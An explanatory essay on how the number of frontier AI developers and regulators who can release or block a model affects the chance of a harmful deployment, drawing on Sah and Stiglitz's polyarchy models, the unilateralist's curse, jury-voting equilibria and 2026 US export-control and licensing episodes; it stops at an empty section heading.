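# How the number of independent frontier AI decision-makers changes the odds of a risky deployment

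## Who can release a risky AI model, and who can stop it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models, and each mostly decides for itself when a model is ready for the public. Governments can sometimes prevent or reverse that decision. Whether a dangerous model is released depends partly on how many actors can release one alone and how many can stop them.

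Four bodies of theory bear on these numbers. Work on the unilateralist's curse deals with well-meaning actors who judge the same risky step differently. Race models deal with rivals who cut corners on safety to get ahead. Veto player theory, from political science, deals with actors who must consent before a policy can change, and bargaining theory deals with parties who try to agree on joint restraint. Their conclusions differ, largely because the actors counted in each are of a different kind.

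### Models, deployments and harm to outsiders

The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that "frontier" is a moving benchmark. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers. Laws need a fixed threshold, which *California SB 53* (2025, in the AGORA legal archive) sets at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, including any later fine-tuning. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into their own software. Access given mainly for development or testing does not count.

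That definition of deployment is slightly too narrow for counting who can cause harm, because a model used heavily inside the company that built it can also slip out of control. SB 53 itself requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. From here on, deployment means either the release of a frontier model to outsiders or its large-scale use by anyone, including the developer.

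How a model is released affects whether anyone can undo the release. OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on servers in the United States and sell access over the internet, so the models' weights (the learned numbers that make them work) never leave the country, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A developer can switch off a model it runs this way. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep a copy, and no later order to the developer will retrieve every copy.

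A bad release can harm people who neither chose it nor use the model. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incidents it covers include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Benefits also spread widely, for example in medicine and science. Here, a deployment is risky when its expected harm to everyone exceeds its expected benefit to everyone, though the developer may still profit from it.

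### Acting alone and blocking

A decision-maker is a developer, regulator or state whose own choice can start or stop a deployment. A company that makes a single decision on release counts once, however many people it employs. Some decision-makers can release a model without anyone's consent, while others can only block a release. A regulator with no model of its own can only block, because a developer must still choose to release any model it approves. A state that builds its own models can both release and block them.

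The power to release a model and the power to stop it can belong to different parties. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by national origin in real time, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had intended this all along, and had in effect shown that it could force any model it thought too dangerous off the market.

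The Commerce Department could block only models within its reach. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download the model and run it on their own hardware. Nothing in the episode shows that GLM-5.2 was dangerous, but an order addressed to Anthropic did not apply to it. When several developers are close to the same abilities, prevention requires blocking comparable releases by all of them, and the department could block only one developer's release.

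### The default

The default is what happens if nobody makes a new decision. Stopping a model requires a decision where the law allows release unless someone forbids it, while releasing a model requires a decision where the law demands approval first.

On paper, US developers can release a frontier model without government permission. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. SB 53 does not require permission either, but a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a model.

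The voluntary framework soon worked differently in practice than on paper. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, and concludes that the framework amounts to licensing. OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

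Congress has bills of both kinds before it. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, making non-release the legal default, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated much the same idea in the spring when he spoke of vetting models "just like an FDA drug", a remark quoted in Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*. Another bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. Under that bill, release would remain the default, and the department would have to notice the danger and act on it, possibly after the harm had begun.

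### Two rules and their errors

Suppose every decision-maker wants to release good models and withhold harmful ones, but each sometimes misjudges a model. How many of these mistakes affect the outcome depends on the rule for combining their judgements. Under an any-one rule, a model is deployed if at least one actor chooses to deploy it, while an all-must-agree rule requires every actor to approve.

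*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for a pair of evaluators to accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, which resembles a market economy, either evaluator can accept a project, and if one rejects it, the other still considers it. In a hierarchy, which resembles a bureaucracy, the first evaluator forwards only the projects it approves, and the second must approve them too.

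Let p be the probability that an evaluator approves a given project. The polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), and the hierarchy with probability p². If each evaluator wrongly approves a bad project one time in ten, the polyarchy accepts 19% of bad projects and the hierarchy 1%. But if each evaluator approves a good project nine times in ten, the polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and the hierarchy only 81%. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives a fuller treatment, in which the arrangement affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine.

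Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to n evaluators. If their errors are independent, the chance that all n reject a harmful project is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it goes ahead is

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ under the any-one rule, and
- pⁿ under the all-must-agree rule.

The table uses p = 0.1 for a harmful model and p = 0.9 for a good one. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

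| Number of actors | Harmful model goes ahead: any-one | Harmful model goes ahead: all-must-agree | Good model goes ahead: any-one | Good model goes ahead: all-must-agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion | almost 100% | 34.9% |

Ten fairly careful actors who can each release a model alone will release a harmful one about two times in three. If each of them has a veto instead, they will almost never release a harmful model, but they will also block about two thirds of the good ones. Rules that require an intermediate number of approvals, such as a majority, produce results between these extremes.

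Which rule does better depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that if the projects on which two evaluators disagree are worth having on average, the polyarchy (any one can approve) does better, and otherwise the hierarchy (all must agree) does. With the error rates in the table, evaluators split equally often on good and bad projects, so a split is no evidence of which kind a project is. If nine models in ten are good, the all-must-agree rule therefore does better only if a harmful release does more than nine times as much harm as a good release does good. With these symmetric error rates, the threshold is the same for ten actors as for two. People who think a bad release could kill thousands will put the ratio far above nine, and people who expect mostly repairable harm may not.

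In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a draft of their longer paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) considered organisations in which a project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. If one veto is enough to stop a project, the results are the same as when everyone must approve it. If only a unanimous veto can stop it, the results are the same as when one approval is enough. On this account, it makes no difference whether projects go ahead or stop by default, provided that everyone reaches a verdict and coordination costs nothing.

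Regulators do not always reach a decision. A hypothetical regulator might run out of time on 20% of models, harmful or not, and wrongly approve 10% of the harmful models it does decide on. If undecided models are released by default, 28% of harmful models get through (the 20% left undecided plus a tenth of the other 80%). If they are blocked by default, 8% get through, but the share of good models released falls from 92% to 72%, assuming the regulator approves 90% of the good models it decides on.

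### Developers in parallel, regulators in series

Frontier AI mixes the two rules. Developers decide independently, and each may or may not also need a regulator's approval. Sah and Stiglitz called this mixture a "polyarchy of hierarchies" and thought it corresponded loosely to a market economy. With three developers and p = 0.1, the chance that a harmful model gets out is 27.1% under the any-one rule. If each developer also needs approval from a regulator with the same error rate, the chance drops to about 3%. If only two of the three have a regulator, it is 11.8%, and most of that comes from the developer nobody can block.

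The number of decision-makers is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know which of them can release an AI model and which can block it. In this simple model, adding a developer raises the odds of a harmful deployment, while adding a regulator lowers them only for the developers it has authority over.

Sah and Stiglitz's analysis applies a little loosely to AI models, because they imagined a single project that passes from one evaluator to the next, whereas rival developers each build their own model. The formulas still apply if "the project" means a dangerous capability that several developers have reached and could each release. They then give the chance that at least one developer releases it, but don't count any extra harm from a second or third release.

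### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas hold p fixed as n grows, but p might change in either direction. Competition might make each developer less careful, while awareness of the other actors might make each more careful. The first version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) lets evaluators choose how strict to be. A firm in a polyarchy knows that some of the projects that reach it are another firm's rejects, so it applies a stricter standard. In the paper's worked example, with gains and losses of equal size, the polyarchy then outperformed the hierarchy when most projects were bad, whereas the fixed-p formulas favour the hierarchy in that case. The result depends on two assumptions. Errors of observation have a limit, so a strict enough firm can screen out every bad project, and each firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. Neither assumption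 seems reliable for a developer judging a frontier model.

The assumption that developers err independently is just as doubtful. Ten developers who rely on the same flawed test for dangerous capabilities will tend to approve the same dangerous model. In the extreme case, where all ten always err together, the harmful model goes ahead with probability 0.1 under either rule, the same as with one developer. Shared errors would make it less risky than the table suggests to have many developers who can each release a model, and would make giving each developer a veto much less protective.

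The 1988 paper also explicitly assumes that evaluators share the same objectives and differ only in judgement. The 1985 comparison leaves out incentives, though it allows that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decision affects others. A developer that collects the revenue from a release while the public carries most of the risk may approve a model that it correctly judges to be harmful on balance. Its p then reflects its willingness to release a harmful model as well as its errors in judgement, so better tests will not reduce p to zero.

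Those who can block a release can also have aims other than safety. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with sole control over releases could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. After the order against Anthropic, another article in Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A regulator that picks its targets for reasons other than danger still makes those models less likely to be released, but its refusals are a less reliable guide to which models are dangerous.

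## Why do more well-meaning actors make a harmful release more likely?

If any one of ten developers can release a model alone, there are ten chances for somebody to misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and proposed a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor's error rate depends on how harmful the action is and how far the actors' estimates tend to stray from the truth, whereas Sah and Stiglitz took each evaluator's error rate as given.

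The paper's clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and the restraint of everyone else who could have introduced rabbits did not prevent it.

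### The model step by step

Suppose n actors can each take the same action, such as releasing a model with a dangerous ability. The action's true value, V, includes its benefits and harms to everyone and is the same whoever acts. Nobody knows V, so each actor makes an estimate, which equals V plus an independent random error d. Every actor cares only about the common good and goes ahead if its own estimate is positive.

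When the action is harmful, V is negative, and an actor goes ahead only if its error is large enough to hide the harm, that is, if d is greater than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is x or less. A single actor then holds back with probability F(−V) and wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V). All n actors hold back with probability F(−V)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

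P = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ

This is the same any-one formula, except that p now depends on the size of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues assume the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so V = −1 describes a harm as large as one standard deviation of the actors' errors. The last column of the table gives the average error of whichever actor is most optimistic.

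| Number of actors | Action taken if V = −0.5 | Action taken if V = −1 | Action taken if V = −2 | Average error of the most optimistic actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% | +0.56 |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% | +1.03 |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% | +1.16 |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% | +1.54 |

At V = −1, a lone actor makes the mistake about one time in six, at least one of four actors makes it half the time, and at least one of ten makes it about four times in five. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that P approaches 1 as n grows, with one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds that limit, no error is large enough to lead to a release, so P stays at zero for any number of actors.

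The worst releases are not necessarily the least likely, because the table gives V in units of error. If developers' tests cannot distinguish a catastrophic model from a mildly troublesome one, their errors are as large as the catastrophe, and the relevant column is one of those on the left, where a harmful release is more likely. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes much the same point about small chances of enormous harm. With so little data on such events, people have to rely on theoretical models, and they come to very different views about what to do.

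Having several actors who can each proceed alone is a problem only for actions that nobody should take, because it also makes good actions more likely. If V = +1, a lone actor takes the action 84% of the time, at least one of two actors takes it 97% of the time, and at least one of five almost always does.

### Why honest and unbiased actors still go wrong

Under the any-one rule, the actor with the highest estimate of V decides the outcome, so adding actors makes a harmful release more likely. This happens even though no actor in the model is greedy and each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it. Pessimism would only raise the number of actors needed to produce the effect. If every actor underestimated V by 0.5 on average, a lone actor would take an action with V = −1 only 7% of the time, but ten such actors would still take it 50% of the time.

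The same pattern occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins, and if the average estimate is about right, the winner has overpaid. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. Unlike a winning bidder, who loses their own money, a developer that wrongly releases a dangerous model imposes the loss on everyone.

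Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a larger group's majority verdict is more likely to be correct if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth while its highest estimate moves further away. With four actors, the most optimistic one overestimates by 1.03 on average, which is just about enough to make an action with V = −1 look harmless. The group as a whole has more information than any of its members, but most of it goes unused when any one of them can decide to release.

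### When any one actor can spoil a good project

The paper also covers the reverse case, in which an action needs everyone's cooperation. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. If five well-meaning actors can each veto an action with V = +1, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 58%, the same as in the table for five actors and V = −1.

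The paper's modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes simply serve a national interest. Others may reflect an honest judgement that differs from the majority's, or at least be defended as one. The United States, for example, said it vetoed a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks.

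Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, uses the symmetry to question the use of the curse to justify censorship. An author who publishes a blog post that everyone else thinks harmful acts unilaterally, but so does a single reviewer who suppresses a post that the rest of the panel thinks is fine. Anyone who cites the curse against a lone developer must therefore also accept it as an argument against a lone regulator who can stop a model that everyone else considers safe.

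The two cases are less symmetrical in practice, because people can often get around a veto. A reader of Davis's post pointed out that when a Security Council member vetoes a measure, a separate coalition can often take the action anyway. Likewise, an AI regulator's veto does not bind developers outside its jurisdiction, but a public release of a model's weights is much harder to undo.

### The principle of conformity

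Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. An actor who pursues the common good and knows that others could also act or block alone should become less likely to do either. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone made it, the group would on average act neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which may show them who has made a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the interests of AI systems, estimates how much this could help. If internal and outside criticism cut the error rate of each of ten groups from 10% to 3%, the chance that all of them avoid a mistake would rise from 35% to 74%. But the actors may not know of each other, and sometimes the information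 they would need to share is dangerous. Well-informed people also go on disagreeing after long discussion.

An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder in an auction bids less than their own estimate of the item's value, because they will win only if everyone else thought it was worth less. Likewise, an actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if all the others hold back, and their holding back is evidence that the action is harmful.

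The size of the correction depends on what the actors believed beforehand. In the paper's example, the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution, so good and harmful actions are equally common. A lone actor should then act on any positive estimate. If there are two actors and one estimates the value at 0.54, that estimate alone suggests a true value of about 0.27, because on average half of any estimate is noise. If the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value drops to zero. So with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to about 1.

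With that threshold, four actors take an action with V = −1 about 9% of the time, down from 50%, and still take one with V = +1 94% of the time. A lone actor who acts on every positive estimate takes these actions 16% and 84% of the time, so the four do better on both counts. In this model, having more developers is dangerous only if they fail to allow for one another. The calculation assumes that each actor knows how many others there are and that all of them use the same threshold. The paper expresses doubt that people can usually make such corrections, because they are poor at this kind of reasoning and the value of a real action is rarely a single number.

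Their last suggestion is that each actor defer to the group when deciding what to do, even if it still thinks the majority is wrong. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting the tallest person decide for everyone. A majority vote is better, because one wild estimate cannot determine the result. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to imagine how one would go. The table compares these methods for five actors, using the same distributions as before. The threshold for five actors is about 1.13.

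| How five actors decide | Harmful action taken (V = −1) | Good action taken (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting does almost as well as pooling all the estimates and far better than either extreme rule. These figures again assume independent errors.

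A vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. The paper's simplest version includes everyone capable of taking the action, but this leaves out people who could have acquired the capability and declined because they thought the action was a bad idea. A poll of frontier AI developers would have this flaw, since anyone who considered such models too dangerous to build would not be a frontier developer. It would also leave out the public, who bear much of the risk. Another difficulty is that an actor may want to vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result.

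Deferring to existing laws avoids the problem of organising a vote, but only within a country. If each nation's developers obey their own government, governments make the decision instead, and the one that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Scientists have occasionally held back across a whole field without a law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

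### The objection from history

Many admired historical figures ignored what their peers thought. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear that following the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also admit that it is "embarrassing" that the principle seems to favor the Catholic Church in its dispute with Galileo.

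"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. In Ellsberg's case, the people entitled to a vote may have included the public, who might have supported the leak. Past societies may also have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If that was just luck, the principle of conformity remains sound today. But if the pressure to conform is still strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

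Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up that last possibility. The paper argues that a general rule of conformity would add to the obstacles to progress, because dissenters already face social pressure, lawsuits, loss of funding and sometimes prison, as well as the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. Hornbein lists Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among the unilateralists who did great good.

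Hornbein's list can't settle whether the curse is mostly good. Good actions almost always go ahead under the any-one rule, so the model also predicts many successful mavericks. An answer would require counting the failures and weighing the damage they did, which Hornbein doesn't attempt. Some of the examples also don't fit the model, which assumes that people share goals but reach different estimates. Schindler and Tubman defied people whose aims they rejected. Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, is remembered for holding back, whereas the curse concerns people who go ahead when others would not.

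The argument about existing obstacles is stronger, but it applies poorly to AI companies. Social pressure and the threat of prison restrain a dissident or a whistleblower much more than they restrain a company launching a product it has spent heavily to build. Hornbein also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where the potential harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Frontier AI poses some of the same dangers, but they are not widely understood, since developers, governments and researchers disagree about which models are dangerous.

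Readers who replied to Hornbein disagreed about whether the past is a good guide to the future. One argued that unilateral action is good until technology allows a single act to do irreversible global harm. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions. For AI, the answer depends largely on the type of release.

### From the model to AI developers

The unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, as Bostrom and colleagues note, though a reversible mistake also does damage before anyone notices it. No developer can recall published weights, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for thorough testing and independent risk evaluation before anyone publishes the weights of a model that might help create weapons of mass destruction.

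Several developers can be in a position to make this mistake at about the same time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how needed for dangerous biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The leading open-weight models of the time from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. If that ability had been dangerous, one company withholding its model would have achieved little.

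Armstrong accepts the paper's argument but thinks that institutions often already deal with the curse by letting others reject what optimists propose. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should usually pass it on, even if the software flags possible side effects, because later trials should catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where that protection is missing or weak: for rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. In 2016 he wrote that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would meet all three conditions. A decade later some of that protection exists, as the order against Anthropic showed, but it covers only developers within a regulator's reach.

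A deeper objection is that rival developers do not all aim at the common good. One reader of Hornbein's essay argued that without this assumption, the model no longer implies that actors will go ahead too often. That is logically correct, since selfish actors might also decline to do something useful that brings them no profit. But when a release is profitable for the developer, a harmful release becomes more likely. If each of five developers adds a private gain of 0.5 to its estimate of V, the chance that at least one will release a model with V = −1 rises from 58% to 84%.

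Private gain undermines the remedies more than it does the formula. If the private gain is 1.5, each developer will release the model even when it knows that V = −1, so sharing evidence achieves nothing, and a majority vote among the five would approve the release. This is why *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats shared goals as essential. Anyone who makes others bear losses without their consent does the same kind of harm, but consulting peers and deferring to them helps only among people who want the same thing. Developers who want different things need a reason to hold back, such as liability, a regulator or an agreement.

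Recent writing on AI uses the term both for honest error and for rivalry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stays close to the original meaning, warning that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. It adds that if one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under human control and shares it, the others are likely to adopt it, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. More actors therefore mean more chances of a solution as well as of a disaster, though a solution helps only those who use it and one disaster could harm everybody.

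Fear of a rival is a different mechanism, though the two can be hard to separate in a real decision. The 2016 paper includes Joseph Rotblat as one of its historical cases. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and he first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and what he told his colleagues led to the start of the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. This was an error of judgement, as in the model, but it was about what a rival would do, and the model leaves rivals out by giving the action the same value whoever takes it.

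*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name to this kind of rivalry. In its model of a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence, an actor that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to move first as the catastrophe it fears gets worse. The actors most worried about disaster therefore have the strongest incentive to race, whereas in the model of Bostrom and colleagues the least worried actor goes ahead. Developers who had honestly underestimated the risk would hold back if they saw evidence that the technology is dangerous, but those who trust themselves more than their competitors could speed up.

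## Does the effect survive when each actor reasons about the others?

In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful release becomes almost certain as the number of actors grows, because each actor goes ahead whenever its own evidence favors release. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* instead considers actors who also reason about what the others know, using the jury-voting model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). The risk then no longer approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, though it can still be high, and the group misses some good releases.

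### Why silence is evidence

Suppose n developers could each release a model with the same new ability, which is equally likely to be good or harmful on balance. Each developer runs its own test, which is right with probability p, greater than one half. They all want a good model released and a harmful one withheld, and they decide at the same time, without seeing each other's results.

Since a developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases, it should decide as if the other n − 1 developers have all held back. If they simply follow their tests, they must all have had bad results. A developer with a good result then has one good result to set against n − 1 bad ones, and the chance that the model is good is

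1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻²)

With tests that are right 75% of the time, this chance is 50% for two developers, 25% for three and about one in 1.6 million for fifteen. So with three or more developers, it is not an equilibrium for each to follow its own test, because a developer with a good result does better to hold back if all the others follow theirs.

But if every developer reasons this way and never releases, no developer can infer anything about the others' tests from their not releasing. A developer with a good result then has only its own result as evidence. That result makes the model 75% likely to be good, so the developer should release after all.

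### Releasing only some of the time

The essay's solution lies between these extremes. Developers with a bad result hold back, and those with a good result release with some probability a. A developer is willing to do either only if releasing and holding back seem equally good to it. That happens when the chance that the model is good, given the developer's own good result and the fact that no one else releases, equals the developer's threshold q, the lowest chance at which it would want the model released. A threshold of 50% means that releasing a harmful model is as bad a mistake as withholding a good one.

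Any other developer stays silent with probability 1 − pa if the model is good and 1 − (1 − p)a if it is harmful. The condition is therefore

p(1 − pa)ⁿ⁻¹ / [p(1 − pa)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)a)ⁿ⁻¹] = q

To solve it, let K = p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) and let R be the (n − 1)th root of K. Then

a = (R − 1) / (pR − (1 − p))

If this comes out above 1, developers always release on a good result, and if K is 1 or less, they never release.

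The essay's example has 15 developers, tests that are right 75% of the time and a threshold of 50%. This makes K 3, R about 1.082 and a about 0.145, so a developer with a good result releases the model roughly 15% of the time. If the model is harmful, each developer has a 25% chance of a misleading good result, and the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − 0.25a)¹⁵, or 43%. If the model is good, the chance that nobody releases it is (1 − 0.75a)¹⁵, or 18%.

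| How 15 developers decide | Harmful model released | Good model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 99% | almost never |
| Each reasons about the others | 43% | 18% |
| One developer decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Reasoning about the others more than halves the risk of a harmful release. But fifteen developers who reason perfectly still do slightly worse than one developer deciding for everybody. If half of all models are good, the fifteen make the wrong decision 30% of the time, compared with 25% for the single developer. Majority voting does far better than either, but it requires the developers to communicate.

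They also can't do better by adopting some other value of a. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), an addendum to the original work on the curse, deals with identical actors like these. When such actors all want the same outcome, the best rule they could all follow is also an equilibrium. If one of them could improve the outcome by departing from the rule, they could improve it further if they all departed from it slightly. In this example, the best common rule is to release on about 15% of good results.

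That looks worse than the outcome under the thresholds Bostrom and colleagues calculated, which let four actors outperform one. The results differ because estimates in their model vary in strength, so an actor can wait for an unusually favourable one. Here every good result is equally strong, so a developer can be more cautious only by ignoring some good results at random. Real test results vary in strength, which favours their more hopeful model, but a safety evaluation that reports only pass or fail loses some of that advantage.

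No company would decide on a release at random, but the randomness can stand for small differences in temperament or circumstances that the model leaves out. Those differences would explain why only a few of several developers with the same good result go ahead.

### Whether more actors still means more risk

As n grows, a falls almost in proportion, so the average number of developers who would release a harmful model settles at a fixed level, about 0.55 in the example. For very large n, the two error rates approach

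- 1 − K^(−(1 − p)/(2p − 1)) for releasing a harmful model, and
- K^(−p/(2p − 1)) for withholding a good one.

In the example these limits are 42% and 19%, so fifteen developers are close to them. Whether risk rises or falls as developers are added depends on the threshold. The table gives the chance that a harmful model is released, again with tests that are right 75% of the time.

| Number of developers | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% |
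|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 19% |
| 3 | 56% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 61% | 43% | 12% |
| Very many | 62% | 42% | 12% |

At a threshold of 30%, developers consider withholding a good model more than twice as bad as releasing a harmful one, and adding developers raises the risk. At 70%, they consider releasing a harmful model more than twice as bad as withholding a good one, and adding developers lowers the risk. Most of the change comes with the first few developers, so going from one to three changes the risk much more than going from five to fifteen.

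The risk is lower at a 70% threshold, but developers also withhold good models. A single developer withholds a good model 25% of the time, fifteen withhold it 67% of the time, and very many withhold it 69% of the time. If developers think a harmful release is more than three times as bad as a missed good one, their threshold is above 75% and nobody releases anything. Even if all fifteen tests came back good, which would be overwhelming evidence when combined, every developer would hold back because it could see only its own result.

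The argument also assumes that rivals who haven't released a comparable model had one and decided against releasing it. A frontier developer often can't assume this, because its rivals may not have a comparable model. Suppose each of fourteen rivals has only a 10% chance of having one, and those that do follow their own tests. The absence of any release then lowers the chance that the model is good from 75% to 59%. That is still above a threshold of 50%, so a developer with a good test result should go ahead. A developer that is ahead of its rivals therefore learns much less from their restraint than one whose rivals are close behind. Unfortunately, the leading developer is also the one most likely to be deciding whether to release a new ability that nobody has tested outside a laboratory.

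### Juries and vetoes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied criminal trials in which the jury must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can then force an acquittal, just as any one developer can release a model. A juror who leans towards innocence should realise that their vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty. So the juror may vote guilty despite their own reading of the evidence. They show that unanimity can therefore produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

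Convicting an innocent person corresponds to withholding a good model. With a threshold of 50%, two developers withhold a good model 6% of the time, three do so 11% of the time, and fifteen do so 18% of the time.

The same reasoning weakens vetoes. Suppose fifteen regulators must all approve a model, and each has a test that is right 75% of the time. If every regulator vetoes whenever its own test result is bad, about one harmful model in a billion gets through. But a regulator with a bad result may reason that its veto matters only if the other fourteen have approved, and that fourteen approvals outweigh one bad result. In the equilibrium where they all reason this way, 18% of harmful models get through, and the regulators still block 43% of good ones. The simple formula's tiny risks for the all-must-agree rule therefore hold only if each actor votes on its own findings.

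Limited communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, both features of real juries, make honest voting easier to sustain. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either one to the model and identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in this equilibrium, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. Regulators could imitate both features by exchanging test results before they vote and by having a refusal send a model back for more testing instead of being final, which would make a lone objection less drastic.

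### When acting costs the actor something

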